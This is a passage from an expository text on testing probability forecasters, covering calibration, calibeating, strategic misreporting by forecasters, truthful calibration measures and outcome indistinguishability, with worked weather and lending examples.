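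The ratio g/f is also the capital of a sceptic who bets against the first forecaster using the second one's probabilities. If the first forecaster is right, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the second ever gets a rank of 0.95 or more is at most 1 in 19. Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved that this ranking is essentially the only one that treats the forecasters symmetrically, protects a correct forecaster in this way, and credits a forecaster when something happens that the other considered much less likely.

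Feinberg and Stewart extended calibration with a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the forecasts of all the forecasters. For example, suppose it rains every other day, one forecaster always says 50%, and another correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. Both are calibrated, but it always rains on the days when the second says 100%, so the first fails the cross-calibration test. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability 1 whatever the others do. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails except under a topologically small set of the processes that could generate the outcomes.

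However, cross-calibration can miss important evidence. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that it doesn't always credit a forecaster when an event occurs that only their rival had ruled out. A single such event can decide a likelihood comparison, but it has no effect on a long-run frequency.

### Contracts that ignorant forecasters refuse

A judge can also try to discourage ignorant forecasters from taking a test. Suppose the judge offers a contract that pays 1 for taking the test but charges 10 for failing it. A true expert who fails 5% of the time expects to gain 0.5. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can do almost as well, and also accepts. With Olszewski and Sandroni's nonmanipulable test, an ignorant forecaster will fail on some sequences. One who judges the contract by its worst case therefore refuses it, though a less pessimistic one may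 still accept.

With two forecasters, the judge needs only one outcome. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each forecaster the rival's squared error minus their own, plus a small bonus. If the true chance of rain is q, the forecaster says p and the rival says r, the expected payment is

$$(r-q)^2-(p-q)^2+\text{bonus}.$$

An informed forecaster reports the true chance, q, and expects at least the bonus. An ignorant forecaster might think the chance could be either 20% or 80%. Any forecast is at least 30 percentage points from one of these, so if the rival knows the truth, the worst-case expected payment is at most the bonus minus 0.09. With a bonus of 0.05, the ignorant forecaster's worst-case expected loss is at least 0.04, so they refuse. Randomising the forecast doesn't help, because it increases the expected squared error.

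The contract relies on the forecaster's fear that the rival knows more, so two ignorant forecasters who agree to announce the same number would both collect the bonus. The judge also has to know which probabilities the forecaster considers possible, because a forecaster who is unsure only between 49% and 51% would accept almost any bonus.

### Beating a forecaster by their own calibration error

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on testing doesn't specify how anyone benefits from finding out whether a forecaster is informed. A judge who mainly wants good forecasts can use whatever the forecaster knows and correct the errors. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, which means beating the forecaster's Brier score by at least the forecaster's reliability term, a squared measure of calibration error.

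This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the judge replaces each 70% with 40%. Foster and Hart showed that a simple rule does almost as well day by day. Whenever the forecaster announces a value, the calibeater announces the frequency of rain on the *earlier* days with that value. The first time a value appears, the calibeater may announce anything, such as the forecast itself.

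| Day | Forecaster | Calibeater | Weather | Forecaster's squared error | Calibeater's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | dry | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 70% | 0% | wet | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | dry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70% | 33% | dry | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | wet | 0.09 | 0.56 |

After five days the calibeater is behind, with a total of 2.41 against 1.65, because the early frequencies are based on so few days. If the same five-day pattern keeps repeating, the calibeater is ahead by day 20. After 100 days its total is about 26, against 33, and correcting every forecast to 40% in hindsight would have given 24.

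Lacking hindsight adds little to the calibeater's error because the daily addition shrinks each time the forecaster repeats a value. Foster and Hart use an identity for the variance to show that, on the i-th day with a given forecast, the addition is 1/i times that day's squared error. Over n days with the same forecast, this adds up to at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. With eleven forecast values and a million days, the total extra error is at most about 137, or 0.00014 per day. The bound holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both. But if the forecaster never repeats a number, the calibeater has no earlier outcomes for that forecast to learn from.

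Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, showed that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in online learning, which is to do nearly as well as the best constant forecast. The calibeater runs a separate learning method for each of the forecaster's values. This gives the best possible rates for several versions of the problem. For yes-or-no outcomes, with k forecast values over T rounds, the total extra costs are:

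| Task | Score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibeat one forecaster | Brier or logarithmic | k log T |
| Calibeat one forecaster | Any bounded proper score | √(kT) |
| Calibeat each of N forecasters at once | Brier or logarithmic | log N + k log T |

The last rate is much better than Foster and Hart's (N + k) log T. For a hundred forecasters with eleven values each and a million rounds, it lowers the bound from about 1,500 to about 160, ignoring constants.

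A calibeater isn't necessarily calibrated. If a forecaster always says 50% when rainy and dry days alternate, the calibeater's forecasts are much like those of Laplace's rule and have the same fault. Foster and Hart also gave a randomised method that both calibeats and is calibrated. Its extra loss and total squared calibration error each have a bound of order $k^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, apart from logarithms. Chen and colleagues reduced the extra loss to k log T, but their bound on the squared calibration error is of order √T. With eleven values and a million rounds, the extra loss falls from about 500 to 150, while the calibration bound rises from about 500 to 1,000, ignoring constants and the omitted logarithms.

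After calibeating, the remaining differences between forecasters come almost entirely from how well they sort the days.

### Informed forecasters with something to sell

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may have reasons to hide them. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a forecaster who cares about what the reader does. The reader believes the forecasts as long as the record looks calibrated, and the penalty for failing the calibration test is larger than anything the forecaster could gain by misreporting.

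In their example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before, so an honest forecaster says 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Suppose the forecaster also sells umbrellas by the day. The reader pays 6 for an umbrella and loses 10 by getting soaked, so buys one when the forecast is at least 60%. The seller can announce 60% on every day with an 80% chance of rain and on a random half of the days with a 20% chance. On average, 75 of every 100 days then have a 60% forecast, and it rains on 40 + 5 = 45 of them, which is 60%.

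| Per hundred days, on average | Honest forecasts | Seller's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Days with each forecast | 50 at 80%, 50 at 20% | 75 at 60%, 25 at 20% |
| Umbrellas sold | 50 | 75 |
| Days the reader gets soaked | 10 | 5 |
| Reader's total loss | 400 | 500 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. Yet a reader who ignored the forecasts and never took an umbrella would also lose 500, so the seller has removed all the benefit of forecasting. The seller's Brier score is worse, but a judge who doesn't know that 0.16 was possible can't tell whether the seller is hiding something. Calibeating can't help either, because the seller's forecasts don't distinguish the two kinds of day that were merged.

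Jain and Perchet proved that if the weather follows a stable random process, merging of this kind is the only misreporting that calibration allows in the long run. The forecaster may replace different true chances with their average, but can't exaggerate. Someone who says 100% after wet days and 0% after dry ones fails, because it rains on only 80% of the "100%" days. A forecaster who doesn't know which days are wetter can also stay calibrated, but all they can guarantee here is the result of saying 50% every day, which is that nobody buys umbrellas. So in this model, knowledge helps the forecaster partly because they can use it to deceive people more profitably.

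### Scores that don't punish honesty

Even a forecaster with no other reason to mislead may misreport if the judge rewards a low calibration error, because honest forecasts can have a larger expected error than dishonest ones. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues found that this gap could be large under every existing measure. For some simple kinds of weather, the expected error of honest forecasts grows like a power of T, while a dishonest forecaster can keep the expected error at or near zero.

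Their remedy is to calculate the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the days. Suppose a forecaster offsets the errors from 10,000 fair coin tosses so that they add up to zero. If the judge then includes each day with probability 1/2, the errors on the chosen days no longer cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 25, compared with about 35 for an honest forecaster. Offsetting still helps a little, but honest forecasts are now within a constant factor of the best possible score.

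Qiao and Zhao wanted a measure that would also protect users with sharp thresholds, which smooth calibration doesn't do. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), they combined random subsets with weights that may jump at a threshold. Under this measure, honest forecasts are again within a constant factor of the best when outcomes are independent. They also proved that no measure can be truthful on every kind of sequence if it both offers this protection and gives accurate forecasts a low error. A little random noise in Nature's probabilities is enough to avoid the worst cases.

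For independent cases, Hartline, Hu and Wu removed the constant factor in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, also from 2025. Their measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a threshold, squares the total error in each bin, adds the two squares, and averages the result over all thresholds. If case i has a true probability of $q_i$ and a forecast of $p_i$, the expected square for a bin B is

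$$\sum_{i\in B}q_i(1-q_i)+\Big(\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-p_i)\Big)^2.$$

When the judge adds the two bins, the first terms have the same total however the forecasts divide the cases. The second terms are zero for honest forecasts and can't be negative, so no forecasts have a lower expected score than honest ones.

Suppose 100 cases have a true probability of 40% and another 100 have a true probability of 60%. Under ordinary calibration error, honest forecasts have an expected error of about 7.8, while forecasting 50% for every case lowers it to about 5.5. Under the new measure, both have an expected total square of 48, so lying doesn't change the expected score. This argument applies only when all the forecasts are made before any outcomes are seen. In a sequence, Forecaster sees the errors so far before choosing the next forecast, and can still lower the expected score by offsetting them.

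## Forecasts that an observer of the sequence cannot refute

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test that reliably passes true probabilities. Outcome indistinguishability is a different requirement, but the theorem that extends it from one patient to many doesn't cover daily weather. The theorem's proof uses a hybrid argument that needs independent cases, and daily weather is a single sequence of dependent days. If a simulation replaces a dry Tuesday with a wet one, the real Wednesday may no longer be a plausible continuation, especially if people also react to the forecasts.

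### Tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues point out that a test has a passing result, which true probabilities should get, whereas neither output of a distinguisher counts as passing. Sandroni's theorem therefore compares an ignorant forecaster with the hypothetical Nature whose true probabilities do worst on the test, and that Nature may be nothing like the real one. Forecasts succeed against a distinguisher if it outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes, so a higher rate can be as bad as a lower one.

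Their example compares outcome rates in two groups. Suppose a distinguisher sees many loans, estimates the repayment rates of northern and southern borrowers, and outputs 0 with probability equal to the difference between them. If 80% of each group actually repay, but a program forecasts 80% for northerners and 60% for southerners, the distinguisher outputs 1 almost always on real outcomes and 80% of the time on simulated ones. If the real rates are instead 80% and 60%, and the program forecasts 70% for everyone, the two figures are reversed, so the advantage is 0.2 in both cases.

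This procedure would be useless as a test. If every northerner repays and no southerner does, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities always fails, so the worst-case standard requires nothing of any other forecaster. But the judge can replace the comparison with two checks that the true probabilities pass, which are whether the average forecast is right in each group. Multicalibration makes the same kind of replacement for any collection of distinguishers that see one case and its forecast.

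Conversely, any good test can serve as a distinguisher. In the simulation the forecasts are the true probabilities, so a test that passes true probabilities 95% of the time passes simulated records at least that often. If the test's advantage is at most 0.05, it must pass real records at least 90% of the time.

### Checking a sequence one round at a time

In a sequence, the judge can average over rounds instead of over a population, and redraw one outcome at a time while leaving the real history in place. Let $x_t$ be the context for round t, such as the date and yesterday's weather, and let $\tilde y_t$ be a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability $p_t$. The forecasts satisfy *online outcome indistinguishability* for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class has

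$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(A(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\mathbb{E}\,A(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\Big)\right|=o(T).$$

The judge can compute the expected value directly as $p_tA(x_t,p_t,1)+(1-p_t)A(x_t,p_t,0)$, without running a simulation. For a distinguisher that outputs 1 when both today and yesterday are wet, the first sum is the number of wet days that follow a wet day, and the second is the sum of the forecasts for all days that follow a wet day.

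Perdomo and Recht prove a lemma that reduces this condition to the weighted forecast errors that defensive forecasting controls. Let Φ(x, p) be a list of weights that may depend on the context x and the forecast p, and let $V_T=\sum_t (y_t-p_t)\,\Phi(x_t,p_t)$ be the list of weighted error totals.

1. Write d(x, p) for A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0), the difference that the outcome makes to the distinguisher. Since y is 0 or 1, A(x, p, y) = A(x, p, 0) + y·d(x, p).
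2. Averaging over the simulated outcome gives A(x, p, 0) + p·d(x, p).
3. Subtracting leaves (y − p)·d(x, p). The term A(x, p, 0) cancels, however complicated it is.
4. Suppose d is a weighted sum of the entries of Φ, so that d(x, p) = v·Φ(x, p) for some fixed list v. The total difference over T rounds is then v·$V_T$, which is at most |v| times |$V_T$|.

If the weights change continuously with the forecast, defensive forecasting keeps |$V_T$| at or below √(MT), where M is the largest squared length of Φ. For example, let Φ contain the number 1, yesterday's weather (1 for wet, 0 for dry) and the forecast itself. Then M is at most 3. For the distinguisher that tests for two wet days in a row, d is yesterday's weather and |v| is 1. Over 10,000 days, the number of wet days that follow a wet day is therefore within √30,000, or about 173, of the number forecast. This holds even if Nature sees each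 forecast before choosing the outcome, so passing is not evidence of expertise.

The √T rate is consistent with the larger lower bounds for ordinary calibration because here each distinguisher's total only has to be small separately. Calibration error adds up the sizes of the errors at all m forecast values, which equals the largest total among $2^m$ distinguishers, one for each way of assigning plus and minus signs to the values. For these distinguishers |v| is √m, so the bound grows as the grid becomes finer.

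### Runs of rain that the averages miss

Suppose the weather repeats a four-day cycle of wet, wet, dry, dry, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. A computer simulating the whole record from these forecasts would toss a fair coin for each day.

| | Real weather | Simulated from 50% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wet days | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two wet days in a row | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three wet days in a row | never | 1/8 |
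| Wet spells that last exactly two days | all | 1/4 |

A distinguisher given only each day's forecast and outcome detects no error. Adding yesterday's weather to the context doesn't help, because half of the days after a wet day are wet. Yet the runs of wet and dry days in the simulated weather don't match those in the real weather.

A distinguisher that is given the last *two* days can detect the fault. It never rains after two wet days, but the forecaster still gives a 50% chance of rain then. Over 1,000 days, a distinguisher that counts runs of three wet days has a real total of 0 and a simulated total of about 125. To be indistinguishable with this context, a forecaster's predictions must average close to zero after two wet days. The weather here is always the opposite of what it was two days earlier, so two days of context are enough to predict it perfectly.

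No fixed number of past days is enough context for every sequence. For any ℓ, a de Bruijn cycle of $2^{\ell+1}$ days contains each pattern of ℓ + 1 wet or dry days exactly once. If the weather repeats this cycle, rain follows each pattern of ℓ days half the time, so a constant forecast of 50% passes every check that uses ℓ days of context, although the weather is completely predictable. For ℓ = 2, one such cycle is wet, wet, wet, dry, wet, dry, dry, dry.

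Checking forecasts against a longer context requires a longer record. Ten days of past weather can form 1,024 patterns, so in 10,000 days each pattern occurs only about ten times on average. An allowed error of order √T, about 100 days, is then larger than the average number of days available to check each pattern.

Even with a long context, the judge redraws only one day at a time. To simulate a three-day storm, the judge would need the forecast for the second day given a simulated first day. That simulated day may differ from what happened, in which case the forecaster never announced the forecast the judge needs. If the forecaster publishes a rule, the judge can apply it to simulated days, but small errors then build up. Suppose the rule for the four-day cycle gives probabilities of 1% and 99% instead of 0% and 100%. Each forecast is off by only one percentage point, and most simulated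 wet spells still last two days. But the simulation errs about once every hundred days, so it soon has the wrong weather on particular dates.

Language models provide such a rule, because they give probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) after any beginning of a text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies distinguishers that see the beginning of a text and its next k tokens together. For texts of n tokens, their advantage is at most

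$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,D}{2n}},$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the model's distributions over whole texts, a measure based on the ratio of the probabilities they assign. If D is 0.02 per token, the bound is 0.1 for one token and 0.5 for 25, so it grows with the square root of k. But this result assumes a probability distribution over texts, whereas the online guarantee covers a single arbitrary sequence.

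### Weeks, rainfall maps and networks

A forecaster can also cover joint statistics by forecasting several events together. On Monday, for example, the forecaster could assign a probability to each of the 128 possible patterns of wet and dry days in the coming week. A three-day wet spell within the week is then a property of a single outcome, so a distinguisher can check for it directly.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend online OI to outcomes with many possible values, to numbers, and to lists of numbers. Their algorithm chooses a random mixture of forecasts, because halving an interval to find a safe forecast doesn't work for lists of numbers. Whatever the outcome, the mixture keeps past errors from growing on average by more than a small tolerance. The algorithm then constructs a probability distribution with the required averages. The error for each distinguisher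 is again of order √T, and the computation is fast enough to allow infinite classes of distinguishers.

In one example, the forecaster announces a joint distribution of rainfall in all fifty American states each day. The distinguishers check the average rainfall in each state and the average product of the rainfall in each pair of states. If a storm that hits Massachusetts usually hits Rhode Island too, the forecasts have to reflect that. A weather ensemble whose members were shuffled separately at each location would fail this check, even though shuffling leaves every local score unchanged. These distinguishers don't examine three states at a time, so the forecasts could still be wrong about patterns that appear only in triples.

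The guarantee is also weak for records of realistic length. Farina and Perdomo scale the rainfall figures so that their squares add up to at most 1 each day. If it rained equally everywhere, the product for a pair of states would be at most 0.02. With no context beyond a constant, their bound on the average error is 4√(3/T), or about 0.07 after 10,000 days (27 years). The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

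*From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) applies online OI to a professional network that changes over time. In each round, the platform forecasts how likely two people are to be connected at the next step. The context is the pair and the whole current network, and distinguishers may use the two people's demographic groups, their number of mutual contacts or the shape of the network around them. The platform may recommend a connection when the forecast is high, so the forecasts can affect the outcomes.

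Many of these distinguishers jump at a threshold, which ordinary defensive forecasting doesn't allow. The algorithm therefore draws at random between two almost identical forecasts, as Foster's does, and Nature must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. The bound on the error is smaller when events are rare, as most connections are. For a distinguisher that gives every round a weight of 1, the bound over a million rounds is about 500 if the forecasts are near 50% and about 100 if they are near 1%.

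OI is also useful to a platform that hasn't yet decided what to do with its forecasts. In the simulated world the forecasts are correct by construction, so acting on them gives an average loss no higher than following any other rule. If one distinguisher calculates the loss from acting on the forecasts and another calculates the loss from the other rule, OI ensures that each loss is nearly the same in the real world as in the simulated one. Acting on the forecasts is therefore almost as good as the other rule in the real world. A forecaster who satisfies OI for all the relevant losses and rules is called an omnipredictor.

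### From a sequence to a fixed predictor

An online guarantee covers the rounds already played, whatever produced them, and implies nothing about tomorrow. A guarantee for a fixed population does cover new cases, but only if they come from that population. The two settings also need different amounts of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines the number of independent cases needed for ordinary calibration and multicalibration, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, do so for OI. For an error of 0.01 per case, the numbers are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

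| Criterion | Independent cases | Rounds of a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 10,000 | between 24,000 and 860,000 |
| Multicalibration on many groups | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OI for a finite list of distinguishers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Ordinary calibration is easy for independent cases because the forecaster can estimate the average outcome and predict it for every case. In a sequence, the average can change after the forecaster has relied on it. When calibration must hold within many groups, one average is no longer enough, and independent cases become as hard as a sequence.

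A method designed for sequences can also produce a predictor for a fixed population:

1. Run the online method on T independent patients. Before each patient arrives, the method has a rule that would give a forecast for any patient.
2. Store all T rules.
3. For each new patient, choose one of the stored rules at random and announce its forecast.

This works because the method fixed each rule before the next patient arrived, so that patient is as fair a test of the rule as a new one would be. The average error on new patients is therefore close to the average error in the online record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/T) for N distinguishers and T patients in the online record. For 1,000 distinguishers, 10,000 patients and δ = 5%, that is about 0.03.

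A stored rule has to be chosen at random separately for each patient. Suppose 30% of patients survive and the online method uses the previous patient's outcome as its forecast, which is enough to get the overall average right. About 30% of the stored rules then give a 100% chance of survival and the rest give 0%. Choosing a new rule for each patient gives an average forecast of 30%, but keeping one rule gives every patient the same forecast of 0% or 100%.

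As a result, two identical patients may receive different forecasts. Noarov and Roth show why drawing one forecast for each type of patient and reusing it can fail. Suppose half the patients are of a type that always dies and half are of a type that always survives. A program gives each patient of the first type a survival forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a forecast of 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. One third of the patients with a forecast of 1/3 survive, as do two thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3, so both forecasts are calibrated. But if the program draws only once for each type and reuses the result, the calibration error is at least 1/6 per patient.

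Such errors largely cancel if no kind of patient is common, and if a kind is very common, the program can estimate its survival rate directly. To handle the kinds in between, Noarov and Roth give each kind of patient an interval that probably contains its true rate and is narrower the more often the kind appears in the data. The online method may only use forecasts near the interval, so fixing the random draws changes little for common kinds. The resulting predictor uses no randomness and needs about as few cases as the best random ones. For a multicalibration error of 0.1, it needs on the order of 1,000 cases, compared with about a million for the best earlier method without randomness, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

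The conversion still works if the forecasts affect the outcomes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts could exist despite this effect, but didn't show how to compute them. Perdomo shows that the online method finds them efficiently. The population has to stay the same, but each person's outcome may depend on the announced forecast in any way.

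Such forecasts can still be the worst ones available. Suppose depositors react so that the chance of a bank run always equals the published forecast. A forecaster who says 50% is exactly right, and no distinguisher can tell the real outcomes from ones simulated using the forecast. But half of the banks fail, and the Brier score is 0.25 because the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecast of 0% would be equally indistinguishable, but it would have a perfect Brier score of 0 and there would be no bank runs.
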